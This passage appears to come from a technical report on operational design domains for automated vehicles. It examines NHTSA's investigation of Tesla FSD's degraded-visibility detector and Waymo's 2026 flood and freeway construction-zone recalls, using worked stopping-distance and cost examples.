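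A low violation rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The document may fit the city well, or the monitor may fail to detect exits from the ODD. The document may also omit a condition, in which case encountering it doesn't count as a violation under the permissive reading. Koopman therefore recommends looking at other failures too. A cluster of perception failures may come from poor training, or from an ODD that omits a type of vehicle or a new style of clothing. The prediction software could mispredict groups of 10 or 20 runners in formation near a military base if its training data contains no such group.

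Koopman allows that an incomplete ODD might be acceptable if the vehicle can always tell when something has forced it outside that ODD. Checking the written attributes cannot meet that requirement for a condition that nobody listed. Developers could at least measure missed violations of the listed conditions, such as a cloudburst that the rain sensor did not detect. They could do this without waiting for incidents by comparing a random sample of drives with independent weather records.

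## Tesla's detector for degraded camera visibility

Tesla has put a runtime monitor into cars that the public drives. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has made the cameras unreliable and alert the driver. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 whether the monitor does this in time.

### A monitor for a car with only cameras

The detector is part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. Tesla used to combine cameras with a forward radar, but in mid-2021 it began moving to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" at that point and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Sunlight does not blind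 radar, and fog affects radar far less than cameras. Without radar, the detector presumably has to judge the cameras from their own images, so it may fail when they do.

Tesla has not published how the detector works. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the detector's logic and for the training data and classification thresholds of a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker", apparently an older and a newer version. The request for training data and thresholds suggests that the detector is a trained classifier. If so, it needs its own coverage assumption, because it may miss glare unlike the glare in its training data.

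NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers can clear does not count. This defines the condition by its effect on perception, which is closer to what a planner needs than a limit in millimetres of rain. But the car cannot check for this condition with a rain gauge, so it has to estimate how well its own perception is working.

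Tesla's public statements set no limit on the weather either. The letter quotes a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and a company post saying that FSD can drive in a whiteout, and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. Social media posts are not an ODD document, but taken literally, these permit driving in every kind of weather and leave it to the detector and the driver to recognise when the cameras have stopped working.

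### What the regulator found

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), and upgraded it 17 months later to an engineering analysis, which usually precedes either a recall or closure.

| | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Preliminary evaluation PE24031 | Engineering analysis EA26002 |
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
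| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents under review |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The detector does not recognise the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The last row shows that NHTSA has shifted its focus from how the car behaves in poor visibility to whether the monitor detects poor visibility in time for the driver to act.

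In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in all of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. It is unclear from the documents whether these crashes raised the total from four to nine.

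The fatal crash happened on an Arizona motorway in November 2023. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* gives the state police account. Just after 5 p.m., a Toyota stopped behind an earlier collision and two people got out to help with traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the helpers, a 71-year-old woman. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Carscoops reports that the car's video shows a road obscured by direct sunlight.

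Glare therefore impaired both the cameras and the driver meant to back them up. An earlier alert might still have helped, since a driver who cannot see the road can slow down. But drivers and cameras both depend on visible light, so their failures may not be independent.

Tesla reported this crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA does not say that the report prompted the update. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

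Tesla's analysis found that the updated detector "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, since an earlier alert might have changed the outcome only slightly. The analysis apparently found no such effect in the other six. NHTSA's stated concern covers both the original and updated versions of the detector.

### How early an alert has to come

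Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle that glare has hidden from its cameras. The driver takes 2 seconds to notice an alert and reach the brake, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers 60 metres before braking and 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres while braking, or 124 metres in all. At its original speed it would cover that distance in 4.1 seconds, so the alert has to come at least that long before the car would reach the stopped vehicle.

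| Time from alert to obstacle at constant speed | Distance at the alert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 150 m | Stops with 26 m to spare |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | Hits the vehicle at 28 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | Hits it at 79 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | Hits it at 108 km/h |

The alert at 2 seconds is correct, because the cameras really are blinded, but it changes nothing. A test that scores each image separately, like the one for the runway monitors, would still count it as a success. NHTSA asks Tesla for counts of correct and false detections, and also for a series of time intervals:

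- from when the obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over
- from first detection to the alert
- from the alert to disengagement

The intervals are more informative here, since a detector could have excellent counts and still alert every driver too late.

If recognition and alerting take 1.5 seconds in the example, the glare has to begin at least 5.6 seconds, or 169 metres, before the stopped vehicle for the alert to come in time. If the car rounds a bend into low sun only 120 metres from the vehicle, even an instant alert comes too late for this driver.

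The software could brake sooner than a person, and with a delay of half a second it would need 79 metres to stop. But since it cannot see the vehicle, it would have to brake because of the glare, and would brake just as hard on every empty road with the same glare. Slowing down before the bend would be safer, and a car can calculate where the sun will be.

### The cost of false alarms

A detector set to alert earlier will also alert more often. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking related to visibility, and whether those changes made the detector miss more real cases. The runway monitors involved the same trade-off between availability and residual hazard, but in Tesla's case unnecessary alerts also lead drivers to ignore later ones.

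In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers. Frequent false alarms would be a plausible reason, but the letter does not give one. If a driver takes one second longer to notice the quieter alert, the warning time needed in the example rises from 4.1 to 5.1 seconds.

The agency has also examined the opposite error. On 2 July 2026, the date of the letter, it closed a separate evaluation, begun in 2022, of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. This gives Tesla some reason to accept more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings, though it does not mean that false braking is harmless in general.

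### Tesla's position and the open investigation

Tesla maintains that the driver is in charge, and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states in a footnote that the system requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On this view, a driver who watches the road will deal with glare whether or not an alert appears. NHTSA replies in effect that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The footnote makes the driver responsible for braking but does not help the driver recognise that the cameras have lost visibility.

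On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla has changed cameras on older vehicles and is working with regulators.

Better images would be a more direct remedy than a better alert, because they would widen the range of conditions in which the driving software works. However, the claim concerns glare, not fog or dust, which block much of the light before it reaches the camera. Engineers also have to recalibrate the detector when the cameras change, because its thresholds were set for the old images. NHTSA asks whether Tesla recalibrated it.

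Musk has conceded part of the critics' case on radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but that no such radar existed and ordinary radar added noise. Noise is a problem when a false radar echo conflicts with a clear camera image. This argument against radar is weaker in heavy glare, when the cameras provide little information for the radar to conflict with.

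NHTSA has also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar detects things that cameras miss.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on individual crashes, photon counting and false alarms. As of early December, the public record shows no recall and no closure of the investigation. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

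Findings about a crash in 2023 may not describe current cars, because the software has changed since then. The latest version in August 2026 was 14.3.7 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). The six incidents under review are more recent and should give a better idea of how current cars behave.

Tesla has also begun to remove the driver. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes them as lacking a permanently attached steering wheel and pedals. An alert to a passenger would be useless in such a car, so the software has to respond to any loss of visibility with a safe manoeuvre.

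### What the crash files leave out

The published files contain nothing about training data. A crash in glare may mean that Tesla, like the example car's team, had few recordings of glare, or that the driving network failed on a kind of scene it had been trained on. NHTSA has asked how many training examples show glare, fog or airborne dust, but only for the two versions of the failsafe. Even a complete answer would not show how well the driving network's training data cover those conditions.

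NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. This request comes closer to the coverage assumption, because a planner needs that distance to choose a safe speed. If the cameras could detect a stopped vehicle from 60 metres in glare, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared could stop in time from up to 92 km/h. However, Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

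The human fallback also distorts the evidence, as it did in Uber ATG's tests. A crash enters the files only if FSD failed and the driver did not make up for it. The files also omit every timely warning the detector gave, so nine crashes with missing or late alerts do not imply that the detector usually fails.

Nor can anyone calculate a crash rate from them. NHTSA's reporting order covers, among others, fatal crashes in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, as Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, explains. Several things make the count unreliable:

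- Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, warns that this could have led to under-reporting.
- Tesla filed numerous reports several months or more after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).
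- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, as a letter from Senator Markey's office points out.

The distance driven is also missing. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a rate for glare would require the mileage driven in glare. More recent crash reports do not supply the missing information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that it is uncertain what the public can learn from them.

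### When one network both sees and plans

FSD also raises a difficulty that the Uber ATG car did not, because Tesla moved FSD's city driving to an end-to-end network with version 12, in early 2024. Such a network turns camera images directly into a path, or into steering and braking commands. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving until its output resembles what the driver did.

In a car with separate components, engineers can test the coverage assumption by comparing reported positions with true ones. An end-to-end network need not produce a position estimate on which its path depends, so there may be no error *ε* to limit. The assumption becomes a statement about the whole system:

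*If present conditions lie in the ODD, then the chosen path is safe.*

The coverage contract between perception and planning now depends on which recordings are chosen for training, which makes it even less visible than before. The degradation detector becomes the main explicit check on whether the cameras can be trusted.

The new statement is harder to test. A network blinded by glare can still follow an empty lane without a mistake, so thousands of safe kilometres in glare are weak evidence unless something was standing in the road. In Sun's simulator tests at Waterloo, a limit on distance error ruled out a night-time condition that the driving results alone would have allowed. Sun could not apply that limit to the end-to-end system because it did not output distances.

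Many end-to-end networks also produce additional outputs, such as a list of detected vehicles for the driver's screen. NHTSA's finding that FSD lost or never detected vehicles ahead may rest on such outputs, and the agency has asked for reconstructions of what the screen displayed. These outputs are useful for investigating a crash, but they do not restore the old boundary between perception and planning. A network can display a vehicle and still plan a path through it, because nothing forces the path to depend on the display.

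One advantage of merging the two steps is that engineers no longer write rules like the one at Uber ATG that treated every "other" object as stationary. Another is that the network could learn to slow down when the image is poor, though this depends on how the drivers in the recordings behaved. Human eyes can cope with some glare that overwhelms a camera, so a driver may have kept going at full speed because they could see that the road was clear. A network trained on many such recordings could learn to maintain its speed when the image shows almost nothing.

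## Waymo's flooded-road and construction-zone recalls of 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis, so there is no driver to receive an alert like the one NHTSA is investigating at Tesla. When Waymo's software cannot handle a condition, the company has to improve it or keep its vehicles away from that condition. In spring 2026 it issued two recalls that relied, at least at first, on keeping vehicles away. A US recall begins with a report to NHTSA that describes the defect and the remedy. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, so it could apply the changes itself without notifying owners.

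### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the water washed it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

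The perception system detected the flooding, but the vehicle drove into it anyway. Waymo defines the defect as a vehicle on a higher-speed road that may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Even a detector that found every flood at any distance would not have corrected this.

The report does not give how far away the water was when the vehicle detected it, but the vehicle slowed, which suggests it had some room. With the reaction time and braking used for the example car, a vehicle travelling at 40 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, and slowing to 20 mph takes 33 of those metres. A vehicle that had slowed to 20 mph when it reached the water would therefore have needed only 8 more metres to stop in time.

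Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle but a poor one to deep water, and the word "potentially" suggests that the software had not determined which was ahead. Cameras and laser scanners mostly detect the surface of muddy water, so its depth is hard to judge. A planner that receives "potentially untraversable" needs a rule for that uncertainty, and the safe rule is to treat the water as impassable until there is evidence that it is passable. Uber ATG's prediction software had a similar flaw, in that it treated an unknown object as one that would not move.

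Waymo left the report's cause field blank and does not explain why the defect is limited to faster roads. One possible reason is that a car that stops in fast traffic may be hit from behind. If the planner was balancing that risk against the danger of the water, slowing down may have been a compromise, although it protected the vehicle from neither.

### Whether the flood was inside the domain

Waymo's most detailed public ODD is for California and does not govern Texas, but it shows how the company describes its domain. In Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the intended domain includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all times of day, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the roadway, so by this description the flooded road was inside the domain.

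The same document describes a second, narrower boundary. Waymo may use "dynamic operating parameters" to restrict some or all of its vehicles at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. If a vehicle encounters conditions outside its current parameters, the software is designed to be able to bring it to a minimal risk condition. The document gives no values for these parameters.

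California reviews the outer boundary of the ODD. Under the procedure described in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a decision by staff of the California Public Utilities Commission, the manufacturer states the ODD in its application, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs the DMV's approval before certain changes, such as expanding the area of operation. Waymo can evidently tighten its parameters immediately, since it did so on the day of the San Antonio flood.

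The commission's staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, after both recalls. The plan accompanied the ODD that the DMV had approved the previous November, which permitted driving in all rain and on freeways. Before the August approval, Waymo had restricted its vehicles in some wet weather, and had taken them off freeways and started to put them back, but the approved document included none of these changes.

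### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Starting on 20 April, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions from the vehicles' "approved scope of operation" where the risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed road was elevated. Waymo called this an interim remedy.

Waymo's vehicles still could not be relied on to stop for deep water on a fast road, so the company restricted their operational domain to try to keep them from encountering any. This is the idea behind Colwell's restricted operational domain, except that no part had failed. Instead, an incident had revealed an ability that the vehicles had always lacked.

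Restricting where the cars can drive is a fast emergency measure, because a company can close a road on its own map within hours, while new driving software needs testing. The restriction is also easy to understand, and if it is too broad, the main drawback is lost service.

Its weakness is that it relies on a proxy. Suppose a city has 100 fast roads, and a heavy storm floods two of them. If the fleet avoids all 100 in heavy rain, it gives up 98 usable roads. If it avoids only the ten that have flooded before, and one of the two flooded roads is among them, it gives up nine usable roads and can still drive into the other flood. Neither rule would keep the fleet off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day. In the terms used for the runway monitors, the first rule greatly reduces availability and the second leaves more residual hazard.

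Neither rule changes what the vehicle does when it reaches the water. NHTSA evidently considered the restriction insufficient. Its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marks the remedy as "not supplied" and requires an amended report describing one. Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy by early December.

### Atlanta, and warnings that come too late

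On 20 May, a month after the restriction took effect, floodwater stranded a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta before authorities had issued a flood alert. Waymo suspended service in five cities.

A domain check that relies on official alerts is late whenever the alerts are late. Suppose a cloudburst begins at 5 p.m., an underpass becomes impassable at 5:15, an official warning follows at 5:30, and the fleet needs ten minutes to clear the area. For 25 minutes, the underpass is dangerous but vehicles can still enter it. If 12 vehicles an hour use the underpass, five will reach the water in that time.

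Alerts also cover large areas, while a flood may fill only a single dip in a road. The people who issue them judge when the public should be warned, not whether a particular driving system can cope. The worst problem is that developers can easily write a check that treats the absence of an alert as meaning the roads are clear. Before the 5:30 warning, such a check would have classed every vehicle as inside its domain, including one standing in the water.

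In San Antonio, the vehicle's software detected the water itself, which is earlier and more precise than any regional alert. A fleet could use the first detection to close the road to every other vehicle, but the first vehicle would still need the missing ability to stop.

A company can instead act on forecasts. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm before it arrived and reduced its fleet, then paused service at about 11 a.m. By then, one vehicle had blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several vehicles caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

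It is unclear from these reports whether the vehicles stopped on purpose or the water stopped them. If they stopped on purpose, they did what the vehicle in San Antonio should have done, and the remaining problem was where they stopped. San Diego's transit agency had warned the utilities commission months earlier that stopped Waymo vehicles could block streets and trolley tracks, but the commission's staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review.

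Five days later, Waymo acted even further ahead of the weather. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company paused rides across the region from 23 November because storms were forecast for Thanksgiving. Acting on forecasts avoids the delay of official alerts, but it also stops the fleet on days when it could have driven. If forecasters predict a severe storm on 20 days a year and streets flood on two of them, a fleet that stops for every forecast loses 18 usable days. A written ODD that includes "all rain" is a poor guide to when the service will run, because the service may close before the rain arrives.

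### Construction zones and two kinds of error

The second recall covers 3,871 vehicles that have the fifth-generation system and can drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way.

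*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's post about one such ride in May. The passenger said the car drove through cones, swerved around large trucks and left the police behind.

Waymo says the software either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which is a planning error, or did not recognise the construction zone, which is a perception error in the broad sense. The report attributes the six Phoenix events to a failure to recognise the closure signs. For the seven Bay Area events, it lists both causes, joined by "and/or", without specifying which applied to each event.

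The two can be hard to separate even with full records. Many planners give each possible path a cost and choose the cheapest. Waymo has not published how its planner works, but a simple version shows the difficulty. Suppose a vehicle can stay in its lane near some other hazard, at a cost of 10, or cross a line of cones. Perception gives a probability *p* that the cones close the lane, and the engineers have set a cost *C* for entering a closed lane. The vehicle crosses the cones if

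*p* × *C* < 10

| Probability *p* of a closure | Cost *C* of entering | *p* × *C* | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Perception, which is unsure about an obvious closure |
| 0.95 | 8 | 7.6 | Planning, which would cross even if *p* were 1 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 9.8 | Either, since a modest improvement in one would keep the vehicle out |

The vehicle crosses the cones in all three rows, and roadside video would look the same in each. In the first row, engineers could also keep the vehicle out by raising *C* above 33, but it would then avoid cones it was unsure of, even where they closed nothing. Better perception would not help in the second row. The third row may explain why a company writes "and/or".

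Under the formula, the confidence required from perception also depends on the planner's settings. When *C* is 20, perception must assign a closure a probability of at least 50 percent to keep the vehicle out. When *C* is 12.5, that threshold rises to 80 percent, so lowering *C* can make an unchanged detector inadequate.

The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a map with current closures could have kept the vehicles off those ramps even if perception missed every sign. The 13 events fell on only three dates. Vehicles with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the number of separate situations the system failed to handle may be much smaller than 13. For the same reason, blocking a ramp after the first entry might prevent several more entries.

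### The freeway restriction and the software update

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had added measures that included better awareness of closures. Those measures did not prevent the Bay Area events a month later. On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, records this second restriction as the interim remedy. Vehicles continued to carry passengers on other streets.

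Banning freeways to avoid construction zones is crude, but a vehicle can obey the ban using only a map and its own position. It does not have to recognise construction zones, which Waymo's vehicles had failed to do. Waymo had no equally reliable boundary for floods, because no map shows where water will collect in the next hour.

The final remedy was a software update, which reached every driverless vehicle between 16 and 29 June. Each part of it addresses a different point at which the old system could fail:

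- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives construction zones a more appropriate priority over other hazards.
- It slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo identifies planned construction zones better in advance, and its remote staff can give more help to a vehicle that has entered one.

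The third change, which the flood recall lacked, makes the vehicle act cautiously when a hazard is possible but unconfirmed. This allows for the times when recognition or priorities fail. Slowing down makes sense in construction zones because hitting a worker or a machine does less harm at low speed.

Waymo reports that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. NewsRadio WFLA's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) dates the return in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to about 30 July, and Barmann, writing that day, expected the Bay Area vehicles within days. The earlier date may refer to a limited first stage. Returning freeways to the domain restored the coverage assumption, because the planner again relied on perception to recognise every closure on every permitted freeway.

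### November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

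The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions. It stopped freeway rides outside California too, so the pause covered all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

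Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that the closed-lane remedy was still in development. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Another report gives 3,871 vehicles instead of 4,488, but 3,871 is the figure from the June recall and may be a mix-up.

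The June update was therefore not enough, though it may have helped. The new closures may have looked different from those used to test the update, or the vehicles may again have prioritized another hazard. The public accounts do not establish which explanation is correct.

The DMV's order gives the agency control over Waymo's freeway restriction. In the spring, Waymo set the restriction itself and lifted it when it judged the software ready. Now the restriction is part of the permit, and Potter reports that before lifting it, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably both detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV is therefore asking for evidence on both perception and planning, which the approved ODD never contained. As of late November, the freeway ban remained in place with no end date.

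### Judging the remedies from outside

Waymo's recall reports disclose more about the cause of a failure than most public documents on automated driving, but outsiders cannot use them to check the remedy. Neither report describes the training data, so it is unclear whether the network had been trained on closure signs like those the six vehicles in Phoenix missed.

The reports also omit the limits Waymo changed. The flood report does not give the amount of rain that now keeps a vehicle off a road, or list the roads removed from the map. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the vehicle stranded in Atlanta was outside its narrowed domain, which would be a failure of enforcement, or inside it, which would mean the new boundary was in the wrong place.

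The number of freeway construction zones that Waymo's vehicles passed is also missing. Thirteen entries would be alarming if the vehicles had passed 1,300 zones, but much less so if they had passed 130,000. No one can calculate how much the June update helped, either. If the vehicles had entered one in every 10,000 closed zones they met before the update, they would have to meet about 60,000 more, independent of one another, without entering any to show with 95 percent confidence that the update had at least halved that rate.

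Waymo's published comparison with human drivers strongly favours the company. Potter cites 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. A footnote in Waymo's letter to the utilities commission states that the human benchmarks are for surface streets, so the comparison supports the service that continued through the recalls but doesn't establish how Waymo compares with human drivers on freeways. It also counts only crashes, so it may omit incidents such as an empty car in a creek or a taxi among road workers.
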